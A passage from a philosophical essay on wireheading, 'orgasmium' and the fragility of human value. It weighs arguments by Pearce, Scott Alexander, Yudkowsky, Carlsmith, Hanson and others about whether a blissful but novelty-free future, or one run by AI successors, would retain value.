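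The variation in mood would prompt people to fix problems, as pain does now. Suppose moods today range from −10 to 10, and engineers raise them to between 70 and 100. A woman whose experiment fails might drop from 95 to 75. She would still have a reason to find out what went wrong, even though her worst day would feel better than anyone's best day does now. An orgasmium mind would stay at 100 whatever happened, so it couldn't tell success from failure.

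This avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection. Pearce's descendants could solve hard problems, make real discoveries and love people who have minds of their own. They could satisfy most of the *31 Laws of Fun*. That leaves a narrower disagreement about whether some events ought to hurt. If the woman's daughter died, she might drop to 70 and still feel wonderful. Some people would think she had failed to grasp what had happened, while Pearce could answer that her agony would do nothing for her daughter. Yudkowsky also cares whether people reach a good life through their own efforts, and inherited bliss may not qualify.

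A strict hedonist objects instead that a constant 100 is more pleasure than a life that varies between 70 and 100. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) discusses this conflict. "Utilitronium" is another name for orgasmium, and the shockwave is a wave of technology that converts everything it reaches into utilitronium. Classical utilitarians, who add up pleasure and subtract pain, seem to have to welcome the shockwave. Negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, don't have to, because a life that never drops below 70 contains no suffering. They also have a reason to preserve capable minds, because only humans or their successors could end the suffering of other animals.

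Yudkowsky imagined such a species in "Three Worlds Collide", a story he published in early 2009. A human spaceship meets two alien civilizations. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as the heart of morality. The Super Happy People have abolished their own pain and are horrified by both the Babyeaters and the humans, who still let their children suffer. They propose a compromise that would change all three species. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment, and the Super Happy People would take on some human and Babyeater values in return.

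The Super Happy People build ships, negotiate and care intensely about the suffering of strangers, so they aren't wireheads, and are much closer to Pearce's descendants than to orgasmium. Yet in one of the story's two endings, the human crew destroy an inhabited star system and kill billions of people to keep the aliens away from the rest of humanity. In the other, the aliens transform everyone. The story suggests that Yudkowsky's worry extends beyond passive pleasure to losing the parts of human life that are connected with pain. But the aliens would also alter people without their consent, which is a separate worry, so a voluntary version of their offer would be a better test of whether a painless life is worse.

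### Alexander's lotus thrones

"Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones", reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, reaches bliss by a different argument. Alexander starts with descendants so powerful that ordinary activities have become pointless. Anyone can have a mansion the size of a planet. Sport becomes a contest to set one's own athletic ability to the highest number. If the authorities insist on original human bodies, everyone can simulate the match molecule by molecule and know the winner in advance. Viewers can tell exactly what a painter was thinking, and the painting can't enlighten them because their minds are already organized as well as possible. Science is either finished or a matter of running the best known algorithm.

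Some of this is doubtful. *Complex Novelty* gives reasons to think that mathematics, at least, would never be finished. A vast mind could predict a football match between human bodies, but it's less clear that it could predict an artist as complex as itself, especially if the artist might also be predicting it. But Alexander's argument requires only that interesting things to do might run out.

He sees two ways for these beings to cope. They could limit themselves by taking on human brains and forgetting they were ever anything more. He gives a "moderate probability" to this having already happened. Or they could delete their capacity for boredom and their desire for art and science, and make themselves deliriously happy whatever happens. He finds it hard not to feel contempt for this second group, whom he pictures in dingy rooms, taking endless hits of a super-drug while their knowledge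 and power go unused.

Then he imagines the same descendants as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones. They are aware of everything that happens in the universe and why, and they accept it all calmly, from the fall of a sparrow to the destruction of a galaxy. Suffering and death no longer exist, so their only duty is to contemplate their own perfection, which fills them with boundless joy. Alexander is surprised to be "pretty okay with this future". The change seems to him "more like a change in decoration than a change in substance", and he ends by asking whether this should worry him.

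One way to find out is to take away the Buddha's features one at a time, starting with knowledge. A Buddha who sits on the same throne and feels the same joy, but knows nothing of sparrows or galaxies, is much like the man in the dingy room and loses much of his appeal. His joy changes too, because he lacks the omniscience that the original Buddha delights in. He is either deluded or delighted about nothing. *Wirehead Hedonism* quotes the Dalai Lama making a similar distinction at a neuroscience congress in 2005. He said he would be the first patient for a safe electrode that removed negative emotions, provided it left his intelligence and critical mind intact.

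If the Buddha had his knowledge back but suffering continued elsewhere, he would watch children burn, be able to save them, and feel boundless joy. That would be worse than the wirehead, who at least doesn't know about the suffering. So the Buddha's idleness is innocent because suffering has ended. But that is a fact about the universe, not his mind, and the wirehead could live in the same universe. Alexander's description of the dingy room doesn't mention whether anyone outside it needs help. If some of our contempt comes from suspecting that the wirehead has abandoned other people, that part should fade once we learn that nobody is left to rescue.

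Equanimity is more complicated because it includes both freedom from craving and a refusal to be upset. The wirehead seems pathetic partly because he needs the next hit, like the woman who kept demanding her stimulator back. But as Sotala pointed out, a wirehead could enjoy the bliss without craving it, and he would then look more dignified. The refusal to be upset is less attractive. A Buddha who felt a little less joy when a galaxy died would be closer to Pearce's ideal, and many people would probably like him more.

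The two pictures differ in more than decoration, because the Buddha, unlike the wirehead, is in touch with reality. Nozick had already given losing touch with reality as one reason not to enter his experience machine. But some of the contrast comes from the furniture and from details that Alexander includes in only one picture.

Alexander's example is still awkward for Fun Theory. The Buddha faces no challenges, learns no new principles and has no friends that Alexander mentions, so by Yudkowsky's standards his life should be nearly as bad as the wirehead's. People who approve of it anyway must either be responding to the religious imagery or think that understanding the universe can be valuable even when there is nothing left to learn. The second explanation is plausible, because we don't usually think knowledge loses its value once someone has finished acquiring it.

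As with the wirehead and the Buddha, much depended on description in a later argument among readers of Alexander's blog. In 2024 Alexander reviewed *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how people might live once technology had solved their practical problems. His readers disagreed about whether people in such a world should engineer themselves to find everything they do purposeful. One compared people who did so to Nietzsche's "last man", a contemptible figure who gets rid of unhappiness by suppressing whatever in himself might object. Another asked whether anyone would really refuse a life in which every experience had a depth of meaning that we can't now imagine, and thought this sounded more like Nietzsche's overman. The critic still wanted people to do purposeful things instead of altering themselves to feel purposeful, an objection that applies under either description.

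### When identical minds count as one

Lotus thrones appear again in Alexander's "Answer to Job" (2015), a comic dialogue in which Job asks God why he didn't make a perfectly just and happy universe. God replies that he did. Its inhabitants have no bodies and live without space or time, because space separates people from what they want and time would change a state that is already perfect. They sit on lotus thrones and contemplate the perfection of all things.

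Job asks why God didn't make every universe like that. God answers with a computational theory of identity, which holds that a person is a particular pattern of information processing. On this theory, two people completely filled with the same bliss are one person, so a second copy of the perfect universe would add nobody. God therefore made every possible variation on it, including one with a cube for a sun. When he ran out, he made universes with a little evil in them, then universes with a lot. He creates every possible being whose life contains more happiness than suffering, and Job is one of them.

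If God is right about identity, denisbider's arithmetic fails. An AI that filled a galaxy with identical blissful minds would have used the whole galaxy to make one blissful mind. Even a hedonist would then want variety, without having to agree with Yudkowsky that novelty is good in itself. But the variety could be trivial. A cubic sun is enough to make a new person, although that person would learn no more from it than from recolored pixels in *Super Mario Brothers*.

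If identical happy minds count only once, identical suffering minds presumably do too, so torturing a thousand exact copies of someone would be no worse than torturing one. Many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that a thousand identical blisses are better than one. A hedonist who rejects the theory for this reason can go back to adding up the bliss of every copy.

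## Whether losing one value would lose almost everything

Yudkowsky thinks a galaxy of orgasmium would have close to zero value, whereas a hedonist who adds up the bliss of every copy gets an enormous total. His best-known statement of this view, *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), argues that unless the future inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards by which we revise them, it will contain "almost nothing of worth".

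Yudkowsky hopes for a galaxy full of strange beings who trade goods we can't imagine and live lives we could never understand, so the future he wants doesn't have to look human. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone who already values that sort of thing sets out to create it. An agent that wants paperclips, his standard example of an alien goal, will make paperclips instead.

### Three imagined minds

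Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each missing one part of human value. The first has nearly all our values but no boredom, so it replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. The second knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The third values everything we value except experience itself. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him somewhat.

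Yudkowsky concludes that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future "null", though he doesn't think every loss would be that serious.

Hedonists agree with Yudkowsky about the third mind, since a universe without experience contains no pleasure. The LessWrong post *Not the end of all value* rejects the idea that certain futures will be worthless, because "even in the worst futures, the stars still shine". But the writer is admiring those stars now, and nobody could admire them in a universe without experience. Yudkowsky's example of a screensaver in a closed room suggests that beauty nobody ever sees adds no value.

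The first two minds are more controversial, because both are conscious and could be extremely happy. Orgasmium has the faults of both, since it repeats a single experience that isn't about anything. If either fault is enough to make a future worthless, then a future filled with orgasmium is worthless, however much of it there is.

Yudkowsky offers little argument for that step. He says a full defense would draw on 75 percent of his Overcoming Bias posts and take more than a day to summarize, so he leaves it for "some other week". His earlier posts do argue that novelty and contact with reality matter, but they don't show that nothing else matters without them. *In Praise of Boredom*, an earlier post, makes the weaker claim that losing boredom, sympathy or consciousness would lose "most of the expected value of the Future". A future that lost 60 percent of its value would fit that description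 and still be well worth having.

### Complexity and fragility

LessWrong's topic page *Complexity of Value* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. One, complexity of value, is the claim that no few simple rules can capture what people care about. In technical terms, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that specifies them would be long. As evidence, the page cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The list ends in "etc.", and nobody knows how many other values that includes.

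Fragility of value is the claim that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most of us would find unacceptable. By analogy, dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

Complexity and fragility don't imply each other. A large library is complex but can lose a book without much harm, while a phone number is simple but useless if one digit is wrong. So a long list of human values doesn't show that losing one of them would be a disaster. The phone number comparison illustrates what fragility would be like, but it doesn't show that value works the same way.

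As an illustration, suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on novelty, contact with reality and enjoyment, then combine the scores by either multiplying or averaging them.

| Future | Novelty | Reality | Enjoyment | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No novelty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| No enjoyment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Orgasmium | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

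If we multiply the scores, a future that scores zero on any one of them has no value. If we average them, a future without novelty keeps two-thirds of its value, and even orgasmium keeps a third.

Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of several components of value would leave almost nothing. A weighted average can't produce that result, even with unequal weights. Losing novelty would leave less than 5 percent of the value only if novelty had more than 95 percent of the weight, and two components can't both have that much. His claim therefore requires the components to depend on each other, as they do in multiplication. One of his readers similarly argued that removing a beam does far more damage to a tower that stands on four large beams than to one that stands on 25 small ones.

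The components could also depend only partly on each other. Suppose value equals enjoyment × (0.2 + 0.4 × novelty + 0.4 × reality). A future without enjoyment is then worth nothing, as almost everyone in this debate believes. But a future without novelty is still worth 0.6, and orgasmium, which has neither novelty nor reality, is worth 0.2.

That 0.2 is the value of joy without a real discovery, which Yudkowsky's 2007 essay left open. The number matters a great deal because orgasmium may take little matter and energy to make. If the resources needed for one ideal life could support more than five equally large portions of orgasmium, the orgasmium would be worth more in total. To avoid that result however little orgasmium takes to make, Yudkowsky needs the number to be zero or repeated bliss to stop adding value. The three imagined minds make a low number seem plausible to people who share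 his reaction to them, but they don't give anyone else a reason to accept it.

### Whether reflection would simplify our values

In 2011, Wei Dai challenged the claim that human values are complex. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution gave us many separate drives, so there is no reason to expect our values to be simple. Wei Dai accepted that our motives are complicated but suggested that we might discard many of them after enough thought.

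When a reader asked whether he would really discard boredom, he said it was plausible. He had asked himself why he disliked the idea of people happily doing the same thing forever, and found an aversion to things that seem too easy. That aversion seemed to come mainly from a wish to show others that he liked a challenge, which didn't seem a good basis for his values. If he did give up boredom, he would have no reason to mourn the future of Yudkowsky's first mind.

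Readers of *Value is Fragile* had already argued about a similar case. Deep Blue, the chess computer, judged positions with a formula of 8,000 parts. One reader thought human values were like those parts, which we could throw away and recreate as long as we remembered the real goal, which for Deep Blue was winning. Another replied that if Deep Blue loved carrying out the 8,000 parts and didn't care about winning, losing them would be terrible. The second reader is right that a value isn't disposable just because it began as a means to something else. But that doesn't answer Wei Dai, who questioned whether we would still love all the parts after examining them.

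Pleasure is also less simple than it looks. Another of Wei Dai's readers pointed out that a utilitarian has to decide how to count copies of a mind, whether to maximize total or average happiness, and what counts as pleasure. Anyone who wanted to fill a galaxy with orgasmium would first have to answer such questions, including whether a program could become ten times more valuable by storing a bigger number in its memory. A wrong answer could leave the galaxy with no pleasure.

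### Whether other minds would get bored

Yudkowsky thinks most intelligent minds would not value novelty and truth. If nearly all of them did, the fragility of these values would matter less, because the future would contain them whoever was in charge. His argument concerns expected utility maximizers, agents that always take the action with the highest average score on a fixed measure of outcomes.

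Such an agent has to divide its effort between exploring, which may reveal better methods, and exploiting the best method it has found. Suppose a day of research means losing that day's output but raises all later output by 1 percent. The research is worthwhile if more than 100 days remain. But improvements become harder to find, and once the expected gain is close to zero, more research is a waste. *In Praise of Boredom* applies this to a paperclip maximizer, which would do a lot of research at first, then spend more and more of its time making paperclips by the best known method. Aliens without our kind of boredom might similarly play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever, and leave the search for a better game to unconscious machines.

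A LessWrong commenter later objected that boredom isn't an accident of human evolution. New information helps with almost any goal, and so do accurate beliefs, because an agent with a false picture of the world makes bad plans. An AI with strange goals would therefore solve mathematical problems, study human history and invent advanced technology. The commenter predicted that its life would inspire far more interesting books than any yet written. The commenter thought such a future would probably contain more human value than all of history so far, though it would not be nearly as good as one built for us.

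Yudkowsky answered in 2009 that a habit can be useful to an agent without being one of its terminal values. An agent that explores only to make more paperclips will stop when exploring no longer helps.

A critic objected that some classes of mathematical problem have no general method of solution, so the agent will never run out of interesting work if any of these bear on making paperclips. Another commenter doubted that such problems would come up often in practice, and pointed to games, where perfect play tends to be dull. *Elden Ring* should give even an expert many hours of challenges, but players have found a way to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place. Working out such a trick is interesting once, but afterwards players only repeat it. The argument from usefulness therefore supports a long period of discovery better than an endless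 one.

Replying to the commenter who had predicted interesting books, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that anybody would be there to see these achievements and was certain that nobody would be there to be happy about them. A hedonist could also make this objection to the third mind, and it doesn't support the claim that a joyful future without novelty would be worthless.

Yudkowsky also considers pleasure more likely than boredom to arise in nonhuman minds. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, he gave an evolved alien species a high chance of feeling something like pleasure and pain, and a medium chance of having human-style boredom. For a paperclip maximizer, he rated the chances medium and low, respectively. So by his estimates, minds that feel pleasure without human-style boredom are a real possibility.

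### How small a difference is enough

Removing boredom entirely is a large change, but Yudkowsky has also suggested that small changes would be disastrous. He wrote that if you had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what an AI produced by following it would fall rapidly.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim that losing one value would lose almost everything in "An even deeper atheism" (2024). The closest he has found to a formal argument for it is "extremal Goodhart", named after the law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two measures can agree closely over a limited range of options but diverge when someone searches a much larger range for the most extreme case. Among the foods our ancestors could find, the sweeter ones were usually nourishing, but the sweetest of all possible substances would have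 no nourishment. Similarly, a future that scores as high as possible on a slightly wrong measure of value might be no better, on the right measure, than a random one.

Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, because someone still has to explain when and why the two measures diverge. He also cites an objection from Katja Grace, an AI researcher. She points out that human faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet programs that learn to generate faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. The errors Yudkowsky imagines may therefore not be the ones that occur.

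Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Several of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. If they still held these views after careful thought, they would be no better than paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standard. Even hedonists might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each seeing the others' orgasmium as worthless. Yudkowsky could reply that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has defended. He dislikes experience machines himself, yet he thinks a universe full of bliss would be much better than one full of paperclips.

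In a second essay that year, Carlsmith separated two claims. One is that futures optimized for slightly different values will differ greatly in worth. The other is that people who start with slightly different attitudes will still disagree after reflection. Either could be true without the other. If all humans would eventually agree, value could be fragile without human disagreements doing lasting harm. Even if they would never agree, they might find each other's ideal futures quite good.

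He also asked how much depends on optimization being extreme. Even a mild preference for paperclips produces little that people want, but paperclips are far from human values. Two agents with slightly different ideas of honesty would behave alike in most ordinary situations, and might diverge badly only if both optimized for their ideas to the extreme. Orgasmium is the result of optimizing for pleasure to that degree. Pearce's gradients of bliss also make pleasure central but allow for much else, so an objection to orgasmium needn't apply to every future that prioritizes pleasure.

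### Whether AI successors would have fun

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander applies these questions to a future run by AI. He writes that the permanent loss of consciousness would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". He would also be more willing to accept AIs as our successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. He treats consciousness as close to a requirement and individuality as a consideration, which is closer to the mixed formula above than to simple multiplication.

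In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They think a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe if we carefully designed it to, but they don't expect this to happen by itself. In the book's online supplement, under *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they do care, and call it a great tragedy that AIs probably won't fulfill these wider values. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, their best guess is that superintelligence doesn't require subjective experience. Their forecast therefore depends mostly on the third imagined mind, which hedonists also reject.

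Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied on the day the book came out that the argument would also apply to our descendants. If minds shaped by training or selection come to want unpredictable things, and joy is rare among possible minds, then our distant descendants will be joyless too. Hanson instead thinks joy is probably common. His comparison is weaker if our descendants keep brains like ours, since we know such brains can feel joy. But he expects culture to change what people want almost as thoroughly as training changes what an AI wants.

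When Vasco Grilo reposted Hanson's essay in January 2026, readers debated whether human tastes could have been predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that nobody could have foreseen the human taste for ice cream or sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Falk Lieder answered that these tastes were predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things, and new products can set them off. Erich Grunewald thought this argument worked for sweeteners but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. If he is right, much of what Yudkowsky celebrates in Fun Theory would have been hard to predict from our origins, and it is equally hard to predict what another kind of mind would have in its place.

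The LessWrong writer jdp is more hopeful in *Varieties of Doom* (November 2025), which takes up Yudkowsky's description of a good future as one of conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. The essay gives a 90 percent chance that AI successors would get bored. Programs that generate text one piece at a time tend to get stuck repeating themselves, so a working agent needs some mechanism to break the loop, and jdp thinks human boredom is one. The essay gives an 80 percent chance that the successors would avoid wireheading, because an agent that cheats itself on small tasks can't complete large ones, so developers have to solve the problem early. This repeats the argument from usefulness but adds that the drive would be part of how the agent works, as it is in people, and might outlast its usefulness.

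The other estimates are 80 percent for consciousness, 90 percent for separate minds, 99 percent for those minds caring about each other if they want fun, and 90 percent for continued learning. Multiplying all six gives about 46 percent, which jdp lowers to a third to allow for whatever the list leaves out. The chance that all six fail is about 4 in 10 million, which jdp uses as an estimate of the chance that nothing of value survives.

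Both calculations treat the six features as independent. A single cause, such as a design that rules out both consciousness and play, could make total failure much more likely. The second calculation also assumes that a future is worthless only if every feature is missing. If one missing feature were enough to make a future worthless, the same estimates would put the chance of a worthless future at 54 percent.
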